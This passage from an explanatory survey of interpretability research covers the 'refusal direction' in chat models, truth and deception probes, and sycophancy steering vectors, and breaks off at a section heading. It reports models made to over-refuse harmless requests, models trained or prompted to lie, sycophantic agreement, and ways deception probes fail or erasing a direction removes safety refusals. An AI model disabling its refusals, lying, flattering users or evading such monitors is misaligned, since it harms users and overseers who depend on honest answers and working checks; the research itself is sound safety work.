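When they announced the result, they had tested the second prediction on 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They added the direction at a single layer, at every token, with the average strength it naturally has on harmful instructions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The models refused instructions that they would normally follow. When asked for five books about machine learning, Google's Gemma 7B replied that providing such a list would be "unethical and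 potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it argued that gamification was inappropriate, addictive and harmful.

The two tests are more convincing together than either is alone. Erasing a direction might simply damage the model, and adding a large enough vector might trigger a stock reply. Those possibilities are less able to explain why the same vector has opposite effects when researchers add and remove it, across models from different companies.

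Arditi and colleagues called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their claim of sufficiency is weaker than sufficiency in Barez and colleagues' sense, because the rest of the model was running as usual.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also acknowledges that it does not explain how the model computes the direction from harmful text, or how the later layers turn it into refusing words. In the notation of the film-review example, it identifies $z$ but neither the function $f$ that produces it nor the function $g$ that uses it. The paper leaves open whether future models will have such a direction. It presents its method as an existence proof and suggests that a better one might find a cleaner direction.

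They also made no claim about what $z$ represents. They called it the refusal direction for convenience, and allowed that it might represent harm, danger or something people have no name for. The ambiguity arises because chat models refuse most harmful instructions and answer most harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's response to it. The gamification reply fits both readings. The direction may have made the model treat gamification as harmful, or it may have made the model decline, after which the model supplied a reason.

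### Harm or refusal?

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on such exceptions. They read the activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last of the marker tokens that follow it. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to.

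At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly had activations similar to those of other requests of the same harmfulness. For example, a harmless request that the model went on to refuse had activations like those of other harmless requests. At the end of the marker tokens, its activations were instead like those of other refused requests, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. The activations therefore seem to reflect the harmfulness of the request first and the model's response a few tokens later.

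Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each position to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two averaged about 0.1. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models. Because both directions induced refusal in Llama 3, a test of induced refusal, like the one Arditi and colleagues ran, can't establish which of the two concepts a direction represents.

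Zhao and colleagues designed another test that can. After each instruction, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, a vector that represents harm should change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while a vector that represents refusal should leave it at "No". Both directions behaved as predicted, so the refusal direction fails Harding's misrepresentation criterion for harm.

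This is the best evidence so far on what the direction represents, but it has weaknesses. "No" is a negative reply, and pushing backwards along the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", so the direction might partly represent negative answers in general. The test of the harmfulness direction has also been only partly replicated. Reblitz-Richardson found that a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B it at first appeared to reverse 23%, but it reversed none in a repeat with vectors of matched size and random directions for comparison.

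Zhao and colleagues built a classifier that labels requests as harmful or harmless from a model's activations at the end of the request. It correctly labelled between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models refused, so it is fairly clear that a model can refuse a request that its activations mark as harmless. For harmful requests that the models answered, the classifier was right 93.9% of the time in Llama 2 but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The evidence that models comply with requests that their activations mark as harmful is therefore strong for Llama 2 and weak for the other two.

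### One direction or several?

Finding one direction that controls refusal leaves open whether others do too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more by a different route. Instead of averaging activations, they trained vectors to have the two effects that the bottleneck hypothesis predicts while leaving the model's other replies alone. They found whole cones of such vectors. A cone consists of every mixture

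$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except zero, where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest directions became less effective as they added dimensions.

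Directions at right angles to each other can still belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, another at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that nearly met this condition, though each new one tended to have less effect on refusal.

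Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that refusal involves multiple distinct mechanisms. If so, the bottleneck for refusal consists of more than one feature. Several signals may add up, with the model refusing when the total is high enough, so that losing any one of them makes refusal less likely. But the researchers trained every direction towards the same target replies, and acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. They also selected vectors for their effects, so their results are weaker evidence that the model relies on each vector during ordinary requests.

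The original direction may also represent more than refusal. Removing this difference in means lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 points in seven models. Either the direction contains something related to truthful answers, or some good answers on that test are a kind of refusal.

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and questions that assume the model has a body. They computed a separate direction for each category in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals clustered together, away from refusals based on missing information or abilities.

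Despite these differences, adding any of the directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The wording varied with the direction: one made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say briefly that it was confused. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. But they mainly compare the directions at strengths where the models refuse almost everything, and directions with quite different effects would look alike there. Even in this comparison, the direction for incomplete requests produced refusals only about half the time in Qwen.

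Removing directions separated the categories more clearly. Without the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. The bottleneck hypothesis is therefore better supported for safety refusals, which Arditi and colleagues tested, than for refusal in general. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. Many categories shared a small core of features, while many other features appeared in only one or a few categories. On this account, the 11 directions are different combinations of partly shared features.

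Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two of the reasons more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, a user might ask for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, which the model can't know, or for a real person's private number, which it shouldn't give. Each of these two requests had a near-identical counterpart that the model could answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. This is higher than most values Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because the matching removed differences in topic and wording.

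A probe trained on safety refusals also classified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing, through a shared component, and then specifies its reason in the last layers. The vocabulary linked to the directions fits this proposal, since the shared direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two refusal directions separates words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. But the asymmetry between the probes is already present in the early layers, so some information about the kind of refusal exists before the supposed commitment. The order in which signals appear also doesn't prove that the earlier one causes the later one.

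### What in a request triggers the signal?

All these experiments start from $z$. Reblitz-Richardson tested part of $f$ by asking which information about a request the refusal signal depends on. The signal could depend broadly on what the model represents about right and wrong, or only on a narrow cue for harm.

The test used 42 pairs of matched requests that lead to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied only the part of the activations that lay along a limited number of directions carrying moral content, then measured what share of the effect of patching whole activations remained. The table gives the results for OLMo-3.

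| Moral directions patched | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding moral content to the patch kept increasing its effect on the model's moral judgement, but its effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. A single direction for harm achieved 0.33. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a cue for harm and not on most of the moral information the model uses when asked for a judgement. The evidence is only suggestive, because the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo-3 is also a poor test subject, since it refused only about 17% of requests at the top of a scale of harmful intent.

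The results were different in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while a single harm direction accounted for only 0.59. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. If these differences are real, refusal directions found with the same method in two models can respond to different things. Researchers could then find the direction in a new model and still know little about which requests will activate it.

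The refusal direction seems to transfer between models more easily than the computation behind it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares a transformer with Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads. A single rotation maps the transformer's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba's activation space, where it still controls refusal. An explanation based on a refusal feature could therefore cover both models, unlike one based on particular attention heads. This supports the direction-finders' choice to explain refusal in terms of features, at least for describing what different models have in common.

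Some models write out their reasoning after reading a request and before answering it. Reblitz-Richardson gave one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, seven harmless requests and began its reasoning with an argument that the request was harmful. The model refused all seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the activations at the end of the request don't determine on their own whether such a model will refuse. An account of refusal in these models would also have to explain how the reasoning changes the refusal signal.

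### How much of refusal this settles

The evidence establishes that, in the chat models tested, refusal on safety grounds depends on a signal in the residual stream, and that one direction captures this signal well enough to control refusal. The direction therefore has a causal role and doesn't merely correlate with refusal. The signal is probably distinct from the model's representation of harm and normally depends on it, though this is less certain. However, the direction that Arditi and colleagues found is not the only one that controls refusal, and refusals for reasons other than safety partly bypass it.

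By Barez and colleagues' definitions, work on the refusal direction is mechanistic research but not yet a mechanistic explanation. Researchers have only partial and conflicting results on how a model computes the refusal signal from the text, and experiments with directions hardly address how that signal affects the words the model writes. Others have since traced parts of both processes as circuits. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill the lights in a room. A developer can use the direction to confirm that the refusal signal was high and to turn it down, but she can't use it to tell whether the word "kill" raised the signal, or which other harmless questions will also raise it.

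## Does a truth probe show what the model uses?

Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction by adding and removing it. Research on truth began with probes, which can show that a model's activations contain information but not that the model uses it.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe an uncle whose stock tips are so consistently wrong that his relative can make accurate forecasts by reversing them. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't invest according to them, so it would be a mistake to call them his beliefs. Similarly, a probe's output can be accurate and depend entirely on a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information.

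### Two older remedies

The problem is older than truth probes. Barez and colleagues date the peak of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers catalogued the linguistic information they could read from activations. These results came into doubt because the probe might have learned the task by itself, with little help from the model, or the activations might contain information that the model doesn't use.

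Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the first doubt. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the neural network could memorise most of the random labels, its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. This supports using linear probes, as most research on truth does.

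Even a good linear probe leaves the second doubt, which is whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Removing one direction isn't always enough, because others may carry the same information. So they trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives three of their results for BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text.

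| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the commonest label) | BERT's word prediction, unaltered | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could find the starts of phrases quite well, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much BERT depended on the property.

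Such a finding holds only for the task tested. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when predicting hidden words.

### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary truth probe needs labels, and people can only label statements they know to be true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model represents as true, even when its output is false, without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

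Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question, they wrote one text with the answer "Yes" ($x^+$) and one with the answer "No" ($x^-$), such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the model's activations on both. Since the two groups differ obviously in their last word, they subtracted each group's average activation to hide that difference. Then they trained a linear probe to give each text a probability $p$ of being true, with the aim of minimising the average of

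$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 every time. The formula doesn't use the correct answers.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for bias towards one answer. Logistic regression trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model was 82.1% without the misleading text and 83.8% with it.

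The probe remained accurate when the model's output got worse, which is promising for lie detection. But this is not evidence that the output depends on what the probe detects. On questions where the probe was right and the model's answer was wrong, something else must have determined the answer.

### Why a perfect score need not mean truth

The CCS formula also gives a perfect score to some probes unrelated to truth. Suppose one probe detects truth with complete certainty, and a second favours "Yes" for every question about animals and "No" for every other question. The table shows each probe's values for $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$.

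| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe | Penalty | Animal probe | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 81? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

For the sum, the animal probe's penalty is $[0 - (1 - 1)]^2 + \min\{0, 1\}^2 = 0$. The probe gets two of the three questions wrong, but its penalty is zero on all of them because it always gives one of "Yes" and "No" a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. A probe that answered all three correctly with 80% confidence would get a higher penalty, $0.2^2 = 0.04$ per question.

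Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for any feature that sorts questions into two groups, some probe reports that feature and has a penalty of zero. They noted that the proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training will find such a probe. Training might still favour truth if truth is the most prominent feature in the activations.

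Their experiments showed that it often isn't. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two other methods that don't use labels fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews, which is no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes identified the random word perfectly instead.

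In a more realistic experiment, the prompt mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one used earlier. In another test, the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them then gave the wrong answer Alice would have given to new questions about companies. The other two methods were less affected.

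Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations did contain the correct answers and CCS had picked out something else. The logical structure of truth may not have contributed much to CCS's original success. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2022 results in which principal component analysis, which ignores that structure, was 97–98% as effective.

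Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure with simple statements and their negations. In LLaMA 30B, their CCS probes had penalties close to zero but were only 50–57% accurate. Most had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation, which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent. At the last layer, their scores averaged 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one.

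Training probes on labelled statements didn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a labelled probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. At the last layer, it classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated versions of such statements, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to 52.6%. Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that researchers can only label statements that nobody seriously disputes. A probe trained on those could be just as accurate if it detected "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online" instead of truth.

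### Truth across topics

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded to these criticisms with simpler and more varied data. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their statements followed fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y". The data also included negated or opposite versions of statements, and statements joined with "and" or "or".

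The negated statements helped separate truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. Truth and probability correlated at −0.63 across the negated city statements and at 0.85 across the ordinary ones. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets, so the models' activations must contain information about truth beyond how probable a text is.

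In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether similar wording could explain this by training a classifier on the words alone. That classifier scored 0.49 on the translations, while the published probes scored 0.97, so the transfer between topics reflects something in the activations.

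Probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" did worse on the same check. Swapping the word reverses which statements are true, so the classifier that saw only the words scored 0.00. The probe for the 13B model scored nearly as low, at 0.07, and the probe for the 70B model scored 0.55, little better than guessing. The good transfer to Spanish came from probes trained on both relations.

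### Moving the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark went beyond probing by changing activations. They first used activation patching to find where truth might affect the output. One prompt contained examples marked TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They copied activations into this run from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". In the 13B model, the answer shifted towards TRUE with three groups of activations, located at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They looked for a truth direction in the group at the end of the statement, where the model has read the whole claim.

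For the main experiment, they took directions from other topics and applied them to Spanish translations. They added the direction when a statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true. Let $D$ be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. The effect on false statements is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

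Suppose $D$ averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.37. The effect is 0.77 / 1.0 = 0.77, so the shift has closed 77% of the gap between the two averages. An effect of 1 would mean that the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
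|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

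Logistic regression, the difference in means and CCS classified the Spanish statements with very similar accuracy. But in the 13B model, the difference in means from the city statements had about six times as large an effect on false statements as logistic regression did. In the 70B model, the methods' effects were much closer.

Marks and Tegmark suggest why two equally accurate probes can differ so much. If the truth direction partly overlaps with the direction for another feature, such as topic, logistic regression tilts the probe's direction to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted direction sorts the examples well, but it is no longer the direction along which the model represents truth.

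The interventions support a stronger claim than the probe's accuracy does. A probe can be accurate by detecting anything that correlates with truth in the data. In the interventions, the researchers kept the text the same and changed only the position of the activations along the direction, so the later layers must have responded to that change. They also responded on a topic that hadn't been used to find the direction. In the notation of the film-review example, this is evidence about $g$, the function that turns $z$ into an answer.

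But this doesn't settle what $z$ represents, because the direction for likely text (last row of the table) moved answers substantially even though it classified truth poorly. The choice of test may partly explain this, since truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark list this as an open question, and they also can't distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

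Each prompt asked for a verdict, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the same signal when it writes an ordinary sentence about Chicago. The researchers pushed activations along the direction instead of erasing it, so they didn't run the test Elazar and colleagues had used for BERT. As with refusal, they didn't identify the earlier function $f$. Patching located activations that matter, but not the heads or MLPs that compare Chicago with Canada.

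### How truth becomes readable

Later research found that the direction changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

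In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple city statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues explain this with two directions, one that reverses when a sentence contains "not" and a general one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction was dominant by the middle layers. Lennart Bürger and colleagues had described both directions in 2024 from a single layer, which Poulis and colleagues regard as one stage in the shift from the reversing direction to the general one.

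The transition may explain some failures on negations, but probably not the ones Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

Truth also became readable later for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and probes transferred less well as the number of reasoning steps increased. These results constrain any account of $f$ by showing when information becomes available. But because they come from probes, they don't show what computes the information or whether the model uses it.

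Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) come closer to describing a mechanism in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. A model can predict such text better if it can distinguish true text from false. Their model memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which improved its predictions. This shows one way a truth direction can arise and why a model might use it. Experiments on pretrained models fit the pattern, but they don't establish that a large model computes truth in the same way.

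### Probes for deception

Safety researchers mainly want to know whether a model is lying. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect this. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe using logistic regression on the residual stream after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B, and tests it on every token of the model's replies in a role-playing dataset. Goldowsky-Dill had earlier worked on path patching, a method for testing circuits, but training this probe does not involve looking for a circuit. The probe is meant to detect lies, so the main test is whether it works on new kinds of lie.

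Probes are very good at detecting the kind of deception they were trained on. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a linear probe for a one-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.999. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on a Qwen model also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, after a conversion that makes activations from different models comparable. However, all the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and they lied because they had been told to.

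*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B more widely. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They also mostly worked on earlier tests of deception, including those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. But they almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which the model gave up its original answer to agree with the user (AUROC of about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the failure doesn't mean there is no general truth direction.

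Probes can also fail when a model plays a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 replies from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. As in the example of Alice's opinions, a probe may track what a character would accept, or some other feature of the prompt.

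One difficulty with all these tests is that researchers must know what the model believes before they can call its output a lie. To address this, Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to lie and checked in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Cooney also tested 31 models that lied because of a prompt, and detectors worked better on the more capable ones. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. Another model that read the written reasoning still reached 82% accuracy (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible there. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

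Even a perfect truth probe could miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

Most of this research concerns detection, but Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect answers. They separated a general truth direction from directions specific to one domain, using the repeated removal method from *Amnesic Probing*. Then they steered Llama 3.1 8B with each direction on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, which means the ratio rose by about 5%. The general direction, which detected falsehood most widely, made the model's answers slightly worse, lowering the log by 0.07 and the ratio by about 7%.

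Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The probe would then be useful for monitoring even though the model doesn't use the general direction itself. The evidence is thin, because the effects are small and the test contained only factual questions. The general direction also included information about sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. A more direct test of whether the model depends on the general direction would be to erase it and check whether the model becomes less truthful.

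## Does a sycophancy vector pick out one cause of sycophancy?

Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on other kinds of truth almost completely failed to detect the falsehoods a model tells to agree with a user. Researchers have nevertheless been steering sycophancy with single vectors since 2023. Later experiments suggest that the behaviour has several causes inside the model, even though one vector can control it.

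### One word for several behaviours

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak poem and mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The chatbot might praise the poem, agree about Sydney, or name Canberra and then back down when the user asks "Are you sure?" In each case it tells the user what they want to hear, but the three responses may have different causes. The chatbot can praise the poem without contradicting any fact it has learned. If it agrees about Sydney, it might be contradicting something it has learned, or it might not know the capital. And the question "Are you sure?" doesn't give the chatbot another answer to adopt.

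*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of agreement with false claims, endorsement of what users did in personal conflicts, support for their political views, and failure to question how they frame a request for advice. Many of these cases have no correct answer, which makes sycophancy hard to tell apart from sincere agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a rating scale for such cases, divides sycophancy into three facets, including excitement and obsequiousness. People tend to view excitement positively, but not obsequiousness.

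A researcher who wants a sycophancy vector has to choose one of these behaviours, or a mixture, before she collects any activations.

### Contrastive activation addition

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) studies sycophancy in the form of agreement with a user's opinions. Later papers often cite it under Panickssery's earlier surname, Rimsky. The method starts from multiple-choice questions in which one answer matches the user's stated views. In one question, the user introduces himself as Harjit, a Sikh, and asks which of two statements about Sikh teachings the model agrees with more.

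The researchers make two copies of each question and add the letter of the sycophantic answer to one and the letter of the other answer to the second. The copies differ by a single token. They record the activation at that token in both copies and average the differences:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \big[a(p, c_p) - a(p, c_n)\big],$$

where $p$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the sycophantic and non-sycophantic letters, and $a$ is the activation at a chosen layer. A letter can carry this information because the model treats it as a commitment: when Panickssery and colleagues let it continue from the letter, it typically justified that answer.

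For sycophancy, the researchers used 1,000 questions about politics and research on language processing. They then added or subtracted the vector at every token after the user's prompt in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat.

| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 7B: probability of the sycophantic answer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
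| Multiple choice, 13B: the same | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended questions, 7B: GPT-4's rating of sycophancy, out of 10 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), 13B: probability of the correct answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 13B: the same | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector made sycophantic answers less likely, but adding it also made them slightly less likely. These results only half support the paper's claim that its method consistently steers multiple-choice answers for all seven behaviours it tested. Adding the vector for corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, did have the intended effect, raising the 13B model's score from 0.57 to 0.83.

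On open-ended questions, adding the sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy ratings and subtracting it lowered them, though the average ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale. Added at double strength, the vector made the model call eating only dessert "a great idea". This transfer from multiple choice to free text is some evidence that the vector captured more than the test format. Panickssery and colleagues contrast it with fine-tuning on the sycophantic answers, after which the open-ended rating was 0.00. But the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions, so it hadn't learned sycophancy that could transfer to free text.

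The effect on other abilities was modest. Subtracting the vector, as a developer would want to, lowered scores on general knowledge by 0.05 and raised them by 0.02 on questions about common misconceptions. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the technique became the standard for sycophancy and the baseline for later methods.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's persona vector method, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025, automates the choice of examples. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a written description of a trait into contrasting responses and filters them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure to base models. For each trait, it uses five pairs of instructions, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite, with 20 questions to extract the vector and 20 different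 ones to evaluate it. A judge model scores how strongly each response shows the trait and whether the response is coherent.

Researchers can monitor a model for sycophancy by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector. The 2025 paper also used the vector to flag training data likely to make a model more sycophantic, and to steer the model during fine-tuning to limit any increase in sycophancy. These uses require the vector to track sycophancy across many conversations, but not to correspond to a single cause.

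Even when the extraction is automated, a researcher still writes or accepts the description of the trait. *Steering at the Source* (2026), another study that extracts persona vectors, describes a sycophantic model as one that "prioritizes user satisfaction by emphasizing praise and agreement". Responses that fit this description will tend to contain both praise and agreement, so the vector will combine them even if the model produces them through separate mechanisms.

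### Separating praise from agreement

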